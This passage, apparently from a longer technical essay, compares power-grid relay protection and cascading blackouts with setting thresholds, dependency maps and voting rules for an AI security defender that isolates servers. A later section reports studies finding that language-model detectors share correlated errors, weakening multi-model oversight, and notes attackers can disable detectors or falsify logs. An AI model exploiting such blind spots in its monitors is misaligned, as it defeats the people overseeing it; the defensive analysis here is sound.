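The island lasted about four minutes. Then overvoltage protection disconnected parts of three substations that supply the Escondida copper mine. This removed 275 megawatts of demand and a device that was working at full capacity to hold the voltage down. The voltage rose to more than 20 per cent above normal, and another 636 megawatts of generation tripped. The island now had too little generation, so its frequency collapsed and the remaining plants disconnected.

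The fault study attributes the collapse to high voltage. Velar attributes it to low frequency, while noting that generators had tripped on overvoltage before and after the split. Each is right about part of the sequence, which began with high voltage and ended with low frequency. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives the physical reason high voltage could lead to low frequency. Voltage depends mainly on local conditions, whereas all the generators on a connected grid share one frequency. High voltage around a few substations tripped enough generators to leave the whole island short of power.

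The remedy an engineer chooses depends on the cause they identify. An engineer who knew only that the frequency had collapsed might ask for more load shedding. But disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage, and high voltage was already the problem. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes load shedding accompanied by overvoltage in Spain and Portugal two months later. The claim that the north could have survived is also harder to assess than the claim about the south, because the conditions Peña lists, such as solar and wind plants reducing their output as the frequency rises, mostly concern the balance between generation and demand rather than voltage.

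### How each disconnection leads to the next

Engineers call a sequence like this a cascade. Each disconnection creates the conditions for the next. When a line is disconnected, the generators and customers at either end stay on the grid, so the power they exchange moves to the remaining routes. Relays on those routes then respond to changes that the first disconnection caused. A relay acts on measurements of its own equipment and has no information about how disconnecting it will affect the rest of the grid.

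A cascade can therefore consist largely of correct trips. The operator reviewed the northern power plants and classed most of the trips it could assess as correct or probably correct. At a 91-megawatt solar plant, it judged that a relay had followed its settings but that the trip was unwanted because there was no fault. A utility that counted only misoperations would find the false trip at the start and some faulty trips later, but would miss the correct trips that helped connect them.

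Each trip also uses up some of the spare capacity that could have absorbed the next one. In Chile, the neighbouring route had almost no spare capacity compared with the power it received. The isolated northern grid then depended on a few devices to control its voltage, and it failed soon after losing one that was already at its limit.

### What to map before isolating a server

An AI defender that isolates the application server in the running example also moves a load. Customers keep sending requests, and other programs keep trying to reach the server. Whether the outage stays small depends on facts that the defender cannot learn by examining the suspicious files. Someone has to collect them beforehand, starting with everything that depends on the server:

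- the services that request data from it, and the services that depend on those in turn;
- every other program that logs in with the account the defender would freeze at the same time;
- the tools that staff would need to investigate the isolation and reverse it.

The tools needed for recovery are easy to forget. In Chile, one of the largest transmission companies lost its remote-control system for three hours after the blackout, and Velar reports that this delayed the recovery. If the server the defender isolated also handles staff logins, the people who could correct the mistake may be unable to reach the controls.

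The map should also show shared components. Two application servers may look like independent backups but use the same database. Isolating that database would stop both, just as restarting one communications controller led to trips on both Chilean circuits.

The next item is failover capacity, meaning the ability of other servers to take over the work. Suppose n identical servers share a load equally, and each is using a fraction u of its capacity. If the defender isolates k of them, each remaining server has to run at

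n × u / (n − k)

If four servers are each running at 60 per cent of capacity, isolating one raises the others to 80 per cent. Isolating two raises the remaining pair to 120 per cent, which they cannot sustain. The organisation should base this calculation on the load at the busiest hour and leave out any server that is down for maintenance. It should also ask how many servers the defender might isolate on the same evidence. If the migration is renaming files on all four, a defender that treats renaming as ransomware may isolate all four, and having enough spare capacity to lose one will not help.

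Isolation can also set off other automatic responses that increase the load or remove more capacity. A program that receives no answer may repeat its request. If every program tries three more times, the remaining servers could face up to four times as many requests from those programs. A health check, which takes servers out of service when they respond too slowly, may then remove a server that is slow only because it has taken on extra work. The overvoltage protection in northern Chile had a similar effect when it disconnected the device holding the voltage down. Other security tools, including the defender itself, also belong on the map. A surge of traffic to a backup server can resemble an attack, and the defender might isolate that server next.

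For each of these responses, the map should record what happened in a test as well as what the documentation specifies, because the two can differ greatly. In two simulations by Velar and colleagues, the grid went dark with the equipment Chile actually had, but would probably have avoided total collapse if that equipment had followed the rules. An organisation can run a comparable test by deliberately isolating the application server at a quiet hour, with staff ready to reconnect it, and recording which other services fail or behave differently.

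The map should also list the defender's own data sources, because a defender may lose one and later regain it. The Chilean relays tripped within nine milliseconds of becoming active again, before anyone could check what they were measuring. When staff restart a defender or reconnect one of its feeds, they should first suspend its ability to isolate machines, and restore that ability only after comparing its alarms with what they know is happening on the network.

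## Setting the threshold for action

Once an organisation has mapped what isolating a system would disconnect, it must decide how much evidence the defender needs before it isolates anything. Protection engineers make the same decision when they choose a relay's settings. In the North American blackouts of 1965 and 2003, heavy load pushed relays' measurements past their settings, and the relays tripped lines that had no fault.

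### How heavy load comes to resemble a fault

A distance relay divides voltage by current and responds to a low ratio. When voltage falls, a line needs more current to deliver the same power, so the ratio falls for both reasons at once:

Z = V² / S

Here S is the apparent power, which combines voltage and current. On a three-phase line, V is the voltage between two conductors and S is the total for all three. Doubling the power halves the ratio. If the voltage drops to 80 per cent of normal and the power stays the same, the ratio drops to 64 per cent. A strained grid often has heavy flows and low voltage together.

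Relays can also use timing. Voltage and current on an alternating-current line rise and fall many times a second, and the current usually lags a little behind. Engineers express the lag as an angle. Ordinary load produces a small angle, usually under 30 degrees. During a short circuit, the inductance of the line itself is the main thing that limits the current, and the angle is more like 80 or 85 degrees. The common "mho" type of relay has its full reach at one characteristic angle, and its reach shrinks at other angles:

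reach at angle θ = full reach × cos(characteristic angle − θ)

The 40-ohm line in the earlier example had a zone 3 setting of 100 ohms. If its relay has a characteristic angle of 85 degrees, it trips for ratios below 100 ohms at that angle, but only below 57 ohms at 30 degrees. The overload in that example brought the ratio down to 94 ohms, so a relay that accounted for the angle would have left the line connected. At the same voltage, it would have tripped only if the current had reached nearly 3,000 amperes.

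This safeguard is weaker when the grid is under stress. Low voltage tends to come with large flows of reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid's electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Reactive power increases the angle. At 50 degrees, the same relay trips whenever the ratio is below 82 ohms, so a line carrying a lot of reactive power can trip at a much lighter load.

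### The 1965 setting that nobody revisited

At 5:16:11 p.m. on 9 November 1965, a backup relay tripped one of five 230-kilovolt lines that carried power towards Toronto from the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant on the Niagara River. According to the Federal Power Commission (1965), which investigated the blackout for President Johnson, the flow on the line had reached the relay's setting of about 375 megawatts. The line could have carried considerably more. Its power moved to the other four lines, pushing the flow on them above their own relay settings, and all five were out within about 2.5 seconds.

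About 1,500 megawatts that had been serving the Toronto area then reversed direction and surged into New York State. Four seconds after the first trip, the grid of the north-eastern United States and Ontario had split into separate sections. The blackout affected about 30 million people and lasted up to 13 hours.

The setting was a response to the opposite failure in 1956, when a breaker did not open during a fault on one of these lines and the Beck plant lost all its generation. The utility, Ontario Hydro, reassessed its backup protection and in January 1963 modified the relays to detect faults beyond the next switching point. To detect faults that far away, a relay had to trip at a load well below its own line's capacity. This was harmless in 1963, when the lines carried much less than 375 megawatts.

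By November 1965, breakdowns at a new steam plant had forced Ontario to import more power, and winter demand was rising. The first line to trip had a relay set to disconnect it at 375 megawatts. The average flow on that line had reached 356 megawatts, only 5 per cent below the setting, and an ordinary fluctuation was enough to trip the relay. The system's operators did not know the relay's setting.

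These events fit the cycle of alternating adjustments that Pond and colleagues describe, and Ontario Hydro changed the relays again after the blackout. The 1963 setting was defensible when engineers chose it, because the failure it guarded against had already happened once. It became dangerous because the load grew and nobody checked the setting against it. The Federal Power Commission recommended that utilities check the relay settings on major equipment immediately and review them frequently as circumstances change.

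### Sammis-Star, 2003

On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in north-eastern Ohio began to fail at 15:05, several of them after touching trees that the utility, FirstEnergy, had not trimmed. Each failure shifted power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped the Sammis-Star line, cutting the last 345-kilovolt path from south-eastern Ohio into the north of the state.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found no fault on the line and no major power swing at that moment. The flow was above the line's emergency rating, the voltage was low, and reactive power was almost ten times its level earlier in the day. All three conditions brought the measurement closer to the relay's trip range, and the relay worked as designed.

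The companies involved disagreed about what counted as an overload. FirstEnergy gave the line an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while a neighbouring utility and two regional coordinators used 1,076. Investigators could not establish when or why the ratings diverged.

In the next five minutes, zone 3 relays and zone 2 relays with similar settings tripped thirteen more important lines. Some of the zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than 200 per cent too far and had no deliberate delay. On one Ohio line, the voltage had fallen to 80 per cent when the relay tripped. A few of the trips had mixed causes. Another Ohio line, for example, tripped on a real fault to ground, reconnected automatically, and later tripped on zone 3. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, and the blackout affected an estimated 50 million people.

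Slower relays would have kept the lines in service only for a limited time, because an overloaded conductor heats up and sags until it touches something. One Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating before it tripped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought that without the fast trips, the grid might have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour, long enough to disconnect some customers deliberately and relieve the remaining lines. It concluded that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it.

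The finding that the relays sped up the cascade is hard to dispute because it is based on recorded trip times. Whether operators would have used the extra time well is less certain. FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed at 14:14, and its control room had already had an hour to act while lines failed. Automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage would have been a more reliable remedy, but north-eastern Ohio had none.

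### The rule that followed

In its 2010 order *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first version of PRC-023, a rule on how much load a line must be able to carry before its own relay trips it, known as loadability. In a July 2026 update, NERC was still working with the sixth version, PRC-023-6.

The rule offers utilities a choice of criteria for each line. Under the basic one, a relay must not trip at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating for about four hours of use. The utility has to check this at 85 per cent of normal voltage and a load angle of 30 degrees. NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* (2024), a draft of guidance that was still awaiting approval in July 2026, gives the formula:

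Z = (0.85 × V) / (√3 × 1.5 × I)

Take a 345-kilovolt line with a rating of 2,000 amperes. At full load and normal voltage, its ratio is about 100 ohms. Under the test conditions, the ratio falls to

(0.85 × 345,000) / (1.732 × 1.5 × 2,000) = 56.4 ohms

The relay must not trip at 56.4 ohms when the angle is 30 degrees. A mho relay with a characteristic angle of 85 degrees has 55 degrees between that angle and the load, so its full reach can be at most

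56.4 / cos 55° = about 98 ohms

If the 40-ohm line in the earlier example had this rating, its 100-ohm zone 3 setting would narrowly break the rule. The Beck relay of 1965 would have broken it by a wide margin, because it tripped at a load below its line's capacity.

The 150 per cent figure is partly a guess about how long a line can endure an overload. According to the draft guidance, it was meant to approximate what a line can carry for 15 minutes and to add a safety margin, but the original study did not separate the two. A utility that has studied a line's 15-minute rating may use 115 per cent of that rating instead. If the 2,000-ampere line could carry 2,400 amperes for 15 minutes, the permitted reach would rise from 98 to 107 ohms, and the utility could keep a more sensitive relay.

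### What a shorter reach gives up

Suppose the 40-ohm line runs from West to Middle, and the next line, from Middle to East, has an impedance of 70 ohms. A fault near East is then about 110 ohms from West, beyond the 98-ohm limit. If the breaker at Middle jams, the backup relay at West will not respond, and generators will keep feeding the fault. The problem is worse if other lines also supply current at Middle, because that current makes the fault appear farther from West.

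This kind of failure led Ontario Hydro to extend its relays' reach. A utility that shortens the reach needs another form of backup, such as a breaker-failure scheme at Middle, which can also disconnect too much. Even so, many regions had stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kilovolts and above by 2004, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

Digital relays can recover some of the lost reach. One method, load encroachment, blocks trips for measurements at the small angles typical of load and leaves the relay's reach at fault angles unchanged. A relay with a full reach of 130 ohms would normally trip at 75 ohms when the angle is 30 degrees, which breaks the rule for the example line. With trips blocked below 40 degrees, the relay complies and can still detect the fault near East. NERC's *Increase Line Loadability by Enabling Load Encroachment Functions of Digital Relays*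 (2005) describes this as raising loadability "without decreasing protection coverage". That is fair for a fault with little resistance, but a fault through a tree or dry ground has a smaller angle and may fall inside the blocked region.

Power-swing blocking instead uses how fast the ratio changes. A fault changes it almost instantly, while a power swing changes it more gradually. The relay therefore has a timer and a second, larger boundary around its trip range. If the ratio takes longer than the set time to move from the outer boundary to the inner one, the relay treats the event as a swing and blocks the trip.

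A steady heavy load can also keep the ratio between the two boundaries. NERC warns in its draft guidance that the relay may then keep blocking and fail to trip when a real fault occurs. One remedy is a second timer that lifts the block when the ratio has stayed between the boundaries longer than it would during a swing. Another is to lift the block when the currents in the three conductors become unequal, which happens in most faults but not in an ordinary swing.

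The same methods apply to a defender that watches for bulk renaming. Suppose the heaviest approved job on the application server renames 2,000 files a minute. Under the 150 per cent rule, the defender could not isolate the server for renaming below 3,000 files a minute, so ransomware renaming 2,500 a minute would not trigger this test. A closer equivalent of load encroachment is to exempt only the approved program, running under its own account, and keep a low threshold for everything else. An attacker who took over that account would benefit from the exemption, so the exemption should be as narrow as the job allows.

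Suspending isolation for the whole of an approved migration resembles power-swing blocking and has the same weakness. Ransomware that starts during the migration would run without interference. The suspension should therefore expire at a fixed time, and end at once if the defender finds something a migration would not cause, such as the deletion of backups.

### Calculating the threshold from the losses

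PRC-023 sets how much legitimate load a relay must tolerate. Its basic criterion depends on a line's rating and voltage, not on how easily the grid could do without the line. An organisation deciding when to isolate a server can also consider how much it needs that server.

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, given everything the defender has observed. L_F is the loss from isolating the server wrongly. L_M is the loss that isolating it avoids when the attack is real. On average, isolation saves p × L_M and costs (1 − p) × L_F, so it is worthwhile when

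p × L_M > (1 − p) × L_F

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > L_F / (L_F + L_M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a missed attack costs 19 times as much as a wrongful isolation, the defender should act once the probability of an attack reaches one in twenty. The sums below are illustrative, not estimates for a real company.

| Situation | L_F | L_M | Act when p exceeds |
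|---|---|---|---|
| Backup server running | $50,000 | $950,000 | 5% |
| Same, with L_M halved | $50,000 | $475,000 | 10% |
| Same, with L_M doubled | $50,000 | $1.9 million | 3% |
| Backup server down | $1.9 million | $950,000 | 67% |

The traditional advice to prefer unnecessary trips fits the first row, where spare capacity keeps L_F small. An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier base-rate example, would justify isolation while the backup server is running but not while the backup is down.

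A 5 per cent threshold also means accepting many wrong isolations. About 19 in 20 alarms just above the threshold will be false, but isolating the server each time still leads to a smaller average loss than ignoring them all. An organisation that chooses such a threshold shouldn't treat every false isolation as proof that the threshold is too low. It should change the threshold when an incident shows that it misjudged the probability or one of the losses. This lets it break the cycle of alternately raising and lowering the threshold.

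### What counts as the loss avoided

L_M is easy to overstate. It is the attack's cost if the defender leaves the server connected, minus the cost if the defender isolates it, which includes the resulting outage. If ransomware would cost $1.2 million with the server connected and $250,000 with prompt isolation, L_M is $950,000.

In the fourth row of the table, L_M stays at $950,000 even though the backup server is down. That is reasonable if the ransomware would stop the service whether or not the defender acts, but wrong if the attacker is quietly copying data. Suppose isolation would prevent $1 million of losses from the theft. With the backup running, isolation costs $50,000, so the net loss avoided is again $950,000 and the threshold is still 5 per cent. With the backup down, isolation costs $1.9 million to prevent a $1 million loss. The defender should not isolate the server even if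 the attack is certain, and the organisation needs a less disruptive response, such as blocking the one connection through which the data is leaving.

The formula compares isolating the server with leaving it alone, but the defender may be able to ask an analyst first. L_M should then include only the extra damage an attack would do while the analyst decides. If the analyst can decide correctly within ten minutes, and an attack would do $50,000 of extra damage in that time, L_M falls to $50,000. With L_F also at $50,000, the threshold for isolating the server without asking rises from 5 to 50 per cent. At three in the morning, with no analyst available until eight, an attack may do most of the original $950,000 of damage before anyone can decide, so the threshold falls back towards 5 per cent.

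### Which inputs are hard to estimate

L_F is usually the easiest to estimate. A company can often work out what an hour without a service costs, and a test isolation can show how long recovery takes. The estimate becomes unreliable when isolating one server disrupts others, or when the defender isolates several servers at once.

L_M is harder to estimate because nobody observes the damage that a successful isolation prevented. Reports of past attacks help, but a few very large losses can dominate the average, and a company may have no comparable case of its own. A rough figure may still be useful. In the table, halving or doubling L_M keeps the threshold between 3 and 10 per cent, while losing the backup server raises it to 67 per cent. An organisation would therefore gain more from giving the defender an accurate reading of the backup's status than from refining its estimate of ransomware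 losses.

The probability p is the most troublesome input. A confidence score of 5 per cent is only usable if about 5 per cent of alarms with that score are real. Checking this takes many reviewed cases. If 10 out of 200 such alarms were real attacks, the true proportion could lie between about 2 and 9 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold. The proportion will also change as attacks become more or less common, and an attacker can produce evidence to raise or lower the score.

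The formula also assumes that the organisation cares only about average losses. A company that could not survive one $1.9 million outage should set a higher threshold than the formula gives, and one that could not survive a major data theft should set a lower threshold. For a hospital, part of each loss is harm to patients, which managers may be unwilling to express in dollars. They can still use the formula in reverse. If they would isolate a system at a 10 per cent probability of attack but no lower, they are treating a missed attack as nine times as bad as a wrongful isolation, and doctors and security staff can debate whether that ratio is right.

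Whoever approves a threshold should record the assumptions behind it, including the service's normal load and the state of its backup, and name someone to recheck them when either changes. A 5 per cent threshold left in force after the backup server fails is out of date in the same way as Ontario Hydro's 375-megawatt setting was in 1965. A defender that can read the backup's status could switch to the higher threshold automatically, just as some relays change their tripping logic when the grid is under stress.

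## Deciding how many detectors must agree

A threshold determines how readily one detector acts. An organisation with several detectors must also decide how many must agree before they can disconnect anything. Protection engineers make this choice whenever they install more than one relay on a line, and it can change an error rate by a factor of 50 or more. The gain depends on the relays making mistakes independently, but language models, which may serve as the detectors in an AI defender, often make the same mistakes.

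### Either, both, or two of three

Suppose two relays protect the same line. If an engineer wires their outputs in parallel, either relay can open the breaker. If the engineer wires them in series, the breaker opens only when both relays send a trip signal. With three relays, the engineer can add logic that opens the breaker when any two agree.

Suppose each relay has probability m of missing a fault in its zone and probability f of tripping falsely during a disturbance elsewhere. If relays err independently, the probability that two of them both miss a fault is m², and the probability that both trip falsely is f².

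When either relay can trip the line on its own, the pair misses a fault only if both relays miss it, which has probability m². The pair trips falsely if either relay does, which has probability 1 − (1 − f)², or 2f − f². When both relays must agree, the probability of a missed fault is 2m − m² and the probability of a false trip is f².

A two-of-three vote goes wrong if exactly two relays are wrong or if all three are. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of a missed trip is

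3 × m² × (1 − m) + m³ = 3m² − 2m³

The same formula with f in place of m gives the probability of a false trip. For relays with a 1 per cent chance of a missed trip and a 2 per cent chance of a false one, the results are:

| Arrangement | Missed trip | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
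| Any of three | 0.0001% | 5.88% |

Compared with a single relay, each two-relay arrangement nearly eliminates one type of error and nearly doubles the other. Two-of-three reduces both, but it misses about three times as many faults as either-of-two and trips falsely about three times as often as both-of-two. The last row shows the arrangement Cibulka describes on Californian transmission lines, which almost never misses a fault but trips falsely nearly three times as often as a single relay.

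### When the relays share a cause of error

Now suppose that a tenth of each relay's errors come from something that affects all three at once, such as a wrong figure for the line's impedance that engineers used in every setting. This shared cause produces a missed trip 0.1 per cent of the time and a false trip 0.2 per cent of the time. Voting can't remove these errors, because all three relays agree on the wrong answer. The other nine-tenths remain independent, and the vote still reduces them:

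missed trips: 0.1% + 3 × (0.9%)² = about 0.12%

false trips: 0.2% + 3 × (1.8%)² = about 0.30%

The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each relay's errors, but for about four-fifths of the missed trips and two-thirds of the false trips by the three relays together. Halving the shared errors would lower the chance of a missed trip from 0.12 to 0.07 per cent, while halving the independent ones would lower it only to 0.11 per cent. An engineer with three decent relays should therefore look for shared causes of error before buying better relays.

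*Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2011) made this comparison for realistic equipment. It used fault trees, which start from an unwanted event and work back to the component failures that could cause it. A tree adds the probabilities where any one failure is enough, and multiplies them where several must coincide. The 44 trees covered relays, batteries, communication channels, wiring, breakers, and the instruments that measure current and voltage. Protection counted as unavailable whenever it could not clear a fault within six cycles (a tenth of a second).

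| Scheme | Unavailable, in millionths of the time | False trips per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2,562 (22 hours a year) | 23,318 (one in 43 years) |
| Either of two | 168 (1.5 hours) | 27,052 (one in 37 years) |
| Two of three, fully separate | 160 (1.4 hours) | 916 (one in 1,092 years) |
| Two of three, with shared parts | 1,464 (13 hours) | 10,182 (one in 98 years) |
| Two of three, with common-mode failures | 1,170 (10 hours) | 1,966 (one in 509 years) |

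Voting among three relays with fully separate equipment cuts false trips by a factor of 30 compared with letting either of two schemes trip on its own. Most of that reduction disappears when two of the three relays share a battery supply, a communication channel and a set of measuring instruments.

The voting formula makes two-of-three slightly worse than either-of-two at catching faults, but Schweitzer and colleagues rate it slightly better, at 160 against 168, where lower is better. Their fault tree counts the vote as failed only if every pair of relays fails, when any one pair is enough. Adding the three pairs raises the two-of-three figure to about 187. The correction makes little practical difference, because 160 of the 187 comes from breakers that fail to interrupt the current, which extra relays can't prevent.

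The inputs deserve more caution. The engineers' employer, a relay maker, had measured its relays' failure rates over many years, but the engineers estimated several other figures from experience. For example, they assumed that common-mode errors in settings and design would be half as frequent as ordinary settings errors. The sevenfold rise in unavailability in the last row results largely from that assumption. The estimate that thorough testing and design reviews would bring it back down from 1,170 to 266 depends largely on the same assumption and on a second one, that such reviews catch 90 per cent of these errors.

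They estimated that moving from the basic scheme to a two-of-three vote would raise the cost from $21,140 to $50,110, provided the batteries, measuring instruments and fibre-optic channels were already there. Sharing this equipment is tempting because separate equipment costs much more than the third relay, but the relay's vote is only worth having if the equipment is separate.

Utilities often try to make relays independent by buying them from two manufacturers. Guidelines in Texas advised against using two identical relay systems, and some utilities there responded by mixing brands. Schweitzer and colleagues reply that rival manufacturers often use the same brands of processors and power supplies, and that most common-mode failures come from wrong settings or designs. Their employer would benefit if utilities bought everything from one company, but the argument about settings is still sound,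 because an engineer can enter the same wrong setting in both brands of relay.

Voting can also fail when the relays differ too much. If only one of three relays is sensitive enough to detect a faint fault, the other two will outvote it. Schweitzer and colleagues therefore recommend that voting relays have similar sensitivity to such faults. In Chile in 2025 there was no vote, so the healthy second set of relays could not block the false trip.

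### Voting only when the grid is stressed

Because false trips do the most harm on a strained grid, Arun Phadke, James Thorp and colleagues at Virginia Tech proposed a rule that changes with the state of the grid. Any one of three relays can trip the line in normal conditions, but two must agree when the grid is under stress. Requiring two lowers the chance of a false trip from 5.88 to 0.12 per cent and raises the chance of a missed trip from 0.0001 to 0.03 per cent, as the last two rows of the earlier table show.

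A decision tree makes the switch. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about measurements from across the grid, such as whether the current on a certain line exceeds a certain value. Engineers derive the questions from simulations of many operating conditions. The measurements come from phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current at widely separated places, timed by a common clock.

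Cibulka's report covers the Californian project that developed and field-tested the idea. Virginia Tech worked on it with two other universities and the state's two largest electric utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison. The trial showed that the method could run on utility equipment. But it could hardly show how many false trips voting prevents, because a single line may go decades without one. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that even a line that either of two schemes can trip would trip falsely only once in 37 years.

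The most obvious objection to voting is delay, since a vote has to wait for the second relay. Virginia Tech engineers tried two designs, according to slides published by the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI, 2016). In one, a master relay collected the votes, which added no delay but required changes to the relays' configuration. In the other, a separate controller counted the votes, which left the relays unchanged. The controller took 1.96 milliseconds on average and 3.18 at most, compared with an average of 1.19 without voting. The added delay is small, since one cycle of North American current lasts almost 17 milliseconds. Waiting for a slow second relay could add more delay than counting the votes.

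Dependence on communications is a stronger objection, particularly after Chile. How serious it is depends on which messages have to arrive in time. If the three relays are in one substation, they can vote locally, and only the instruction to start or stop voting has to come over a communications link. Stress often builds up over minutes or hours, so that instruction can arrive a few seconds late without much harm. If the link fails, the relays can go back to the ordinary rule. Jena, Samantaray and Panigrahi (2018), in *A New Adaptive Dependability-Security Approach to Enhance Wide Area Back-Up Protection*, proposed a later design that depends more heavily on communications. It combines a distance relay with a second judgement based on measurements from across the grid. They tested it on models of the New England and northern Indian grids, which can't reproduce every way a real network loses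 messages.

The decision tree may also misclassify the grid. If it classes a stressed grid as normal, any relay can still trip the line, so protection is no worse than before the scheme. If it classes a normal grid as stressed, the relays vote unnecessarily, and the chance of a missed trip rises to 0.03 per cent, or 0.12 per cent with shared errors. If a trip is missed, backup protection should clear the fault. Neither mistake does much harm, which is a good reason to switch between two tolerable rules rather than between tripping freely and never tripping. The tree is least reliable in conditions that the simulations left out, which a cascade can easily produce.

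### Three models are not three votes

An organisation might try to copy the two-of-three vote by running three instances of one AI model and isolating a server when two report an attack. But the instances have the same weights, the numbers that training produced, so they share any flaws from training. If the model never learned what a bulk migration looks like, all three will probably mistake it for ransomware. Randomness in how the model generates text can make the instances disagree, and a vote will filter out errors of that sort, but not the errors they share.

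Models from different companies do better, but not by much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then converted the correlation between the models' errors into a number of effective votes:

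effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A group of k models provides the equivalent of k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine models provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

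Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But a separate test with definite answers gave a similar result of 2.0 effective votes.

Other tests point the same way:

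- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models predicted. No vote can get such a problem right.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, on average.
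- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend as models become more capable. These tests covered language, law, mathematics and forecasting, so the correlations may not carry over to security alerts. Even so, the results make it a poor default to assume that detectors err independently.

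Mixing model families deserves a closer look, since it is the easiest remedy to buy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims. If each model wrongly accepts a fraction p of the false claims, and r is again the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

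p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing two equally accurate models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the benefit of mixing families is largely illusory.

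That conclusion depends partly on how often their models were wrong. When p is large, p² makes up much of the chance of a joint error, and the correlation matters less. For detectors with the 2 per cent false-trip rate of the earlier relays, p² is only 0.04 per cent. A correlation of 0.36 would raise the chance of a joint false trip to 0.75 per cent, and one of 0.26 would raise it to 0.55 per cent. Mixing families would then prevent about a quarter of the joint errors, if it reduced the correlation as much for security alerts as it did for these claims. Joint errors would still be about 14 times as common as with independent detectors.

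### One log, three readers

Even three models with nothing in common will fail together if they read the same corrupted record. Suppose a fault in the logging system drops the name of the program renaming files on the application server. The migration tool then looks like an unknown program, and all three models may reasonably conclude that it is ransomware. An attacker could cause the opposite error by deleting the entries that show the intrusion. The log has the same role as the measuring instruments that two relays shared in the fault trees.

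In the earlier base-rate example, only 99 of about 1,099 alarms were real. Suppose a second detector, using separate evidence, confirms 90 per cent of the real alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 89 real alarms and 20 false ones, so a confirmed alarm has an 82 per cent chance of being real. This is above the 67 per cent cost-based threshold for isolating the server while its backup is down, so isolation would be justified. If the second detector reads the same log as the first, it might still confirm 90 per cent of the real alarms but also half of the false ones. A confirmed alarm would then have only a 15 per cent chance of being real, even though two detectors agree.

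Independent evidence about the renaming has to come from systems that the same fault or the same intruder would not affect:

| Source | What it can reveal | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule of approved changes | Whether staff planned a migration of this server at this hour | Staff start late or forget to record the work |
| Storage system | Whether the new files look random, as encrypted data does | The migration itself encrypts or compresses files |
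| Network sensor outside the server | Whether data is flowing to the migration's planned destination | Ransomware that sends nothing, or a migration within one server |
| Decoy files that no approved job should touch | Whether a program is altering everything it finds | A migration that moves whole folders, decoys included |

Separate systems aren't necessarily independent. If one administrator's password gives access to the server's log, the change schedule and the storage alerts, a thief with that password can falsify all three. For every pair of sources, the organisation should ask which single failure, software update or stolen credential would corrupt both. It should then test the answer by counting how often both were wrong in the same past incident.

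The organisation also needs a rule for detectors that stop reporting. If two detectors must agree and silence counts as a vote against isolation, an attacker can block every isolation by disabling one of them. If one of three detectors is lost, the organisation has to choose between the two-relay arrangements. Requiring both remaining detectors to agree makes missed attacks more likely, while letting either act makes wrongful isolations more likely. The organisation should make that choice in advance for each server. A reasonable version of the Virginia Tech scheme would let one detector isolate the application server while its backup is running and require two when the backup is down. An attacker who knows this might disable the backup first to trigger the stricter rule, so the defender should treat an unexplained loss of the backup as a possible sign of attack.

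## Checking what happens when many devices react at once

An organisation can choose a sensible threshold and voting rule for every server and still lose many servers in the same minute, because one event may look like an attack on all of them. Relays have the same weakness. The owner of a solar farm or a data centre sets its relays to protect that site, and the settings may be reasonable there. If hundreds of owners choose similar settings, a modest disturbance can disconnect all their sites within seconds, and the grid loses far more than the single element the N-1 criterion allows for.

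### How Spain lost its voltage margin

On 28 April 2025 a blackout cut power to about 55 million people in Spain and Portugal and, briefly, to a small part of France. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (March 2026), calls the event the first of its kind. High voltage drove the disconnections, whereas engineers had mostly worried about low voltage.

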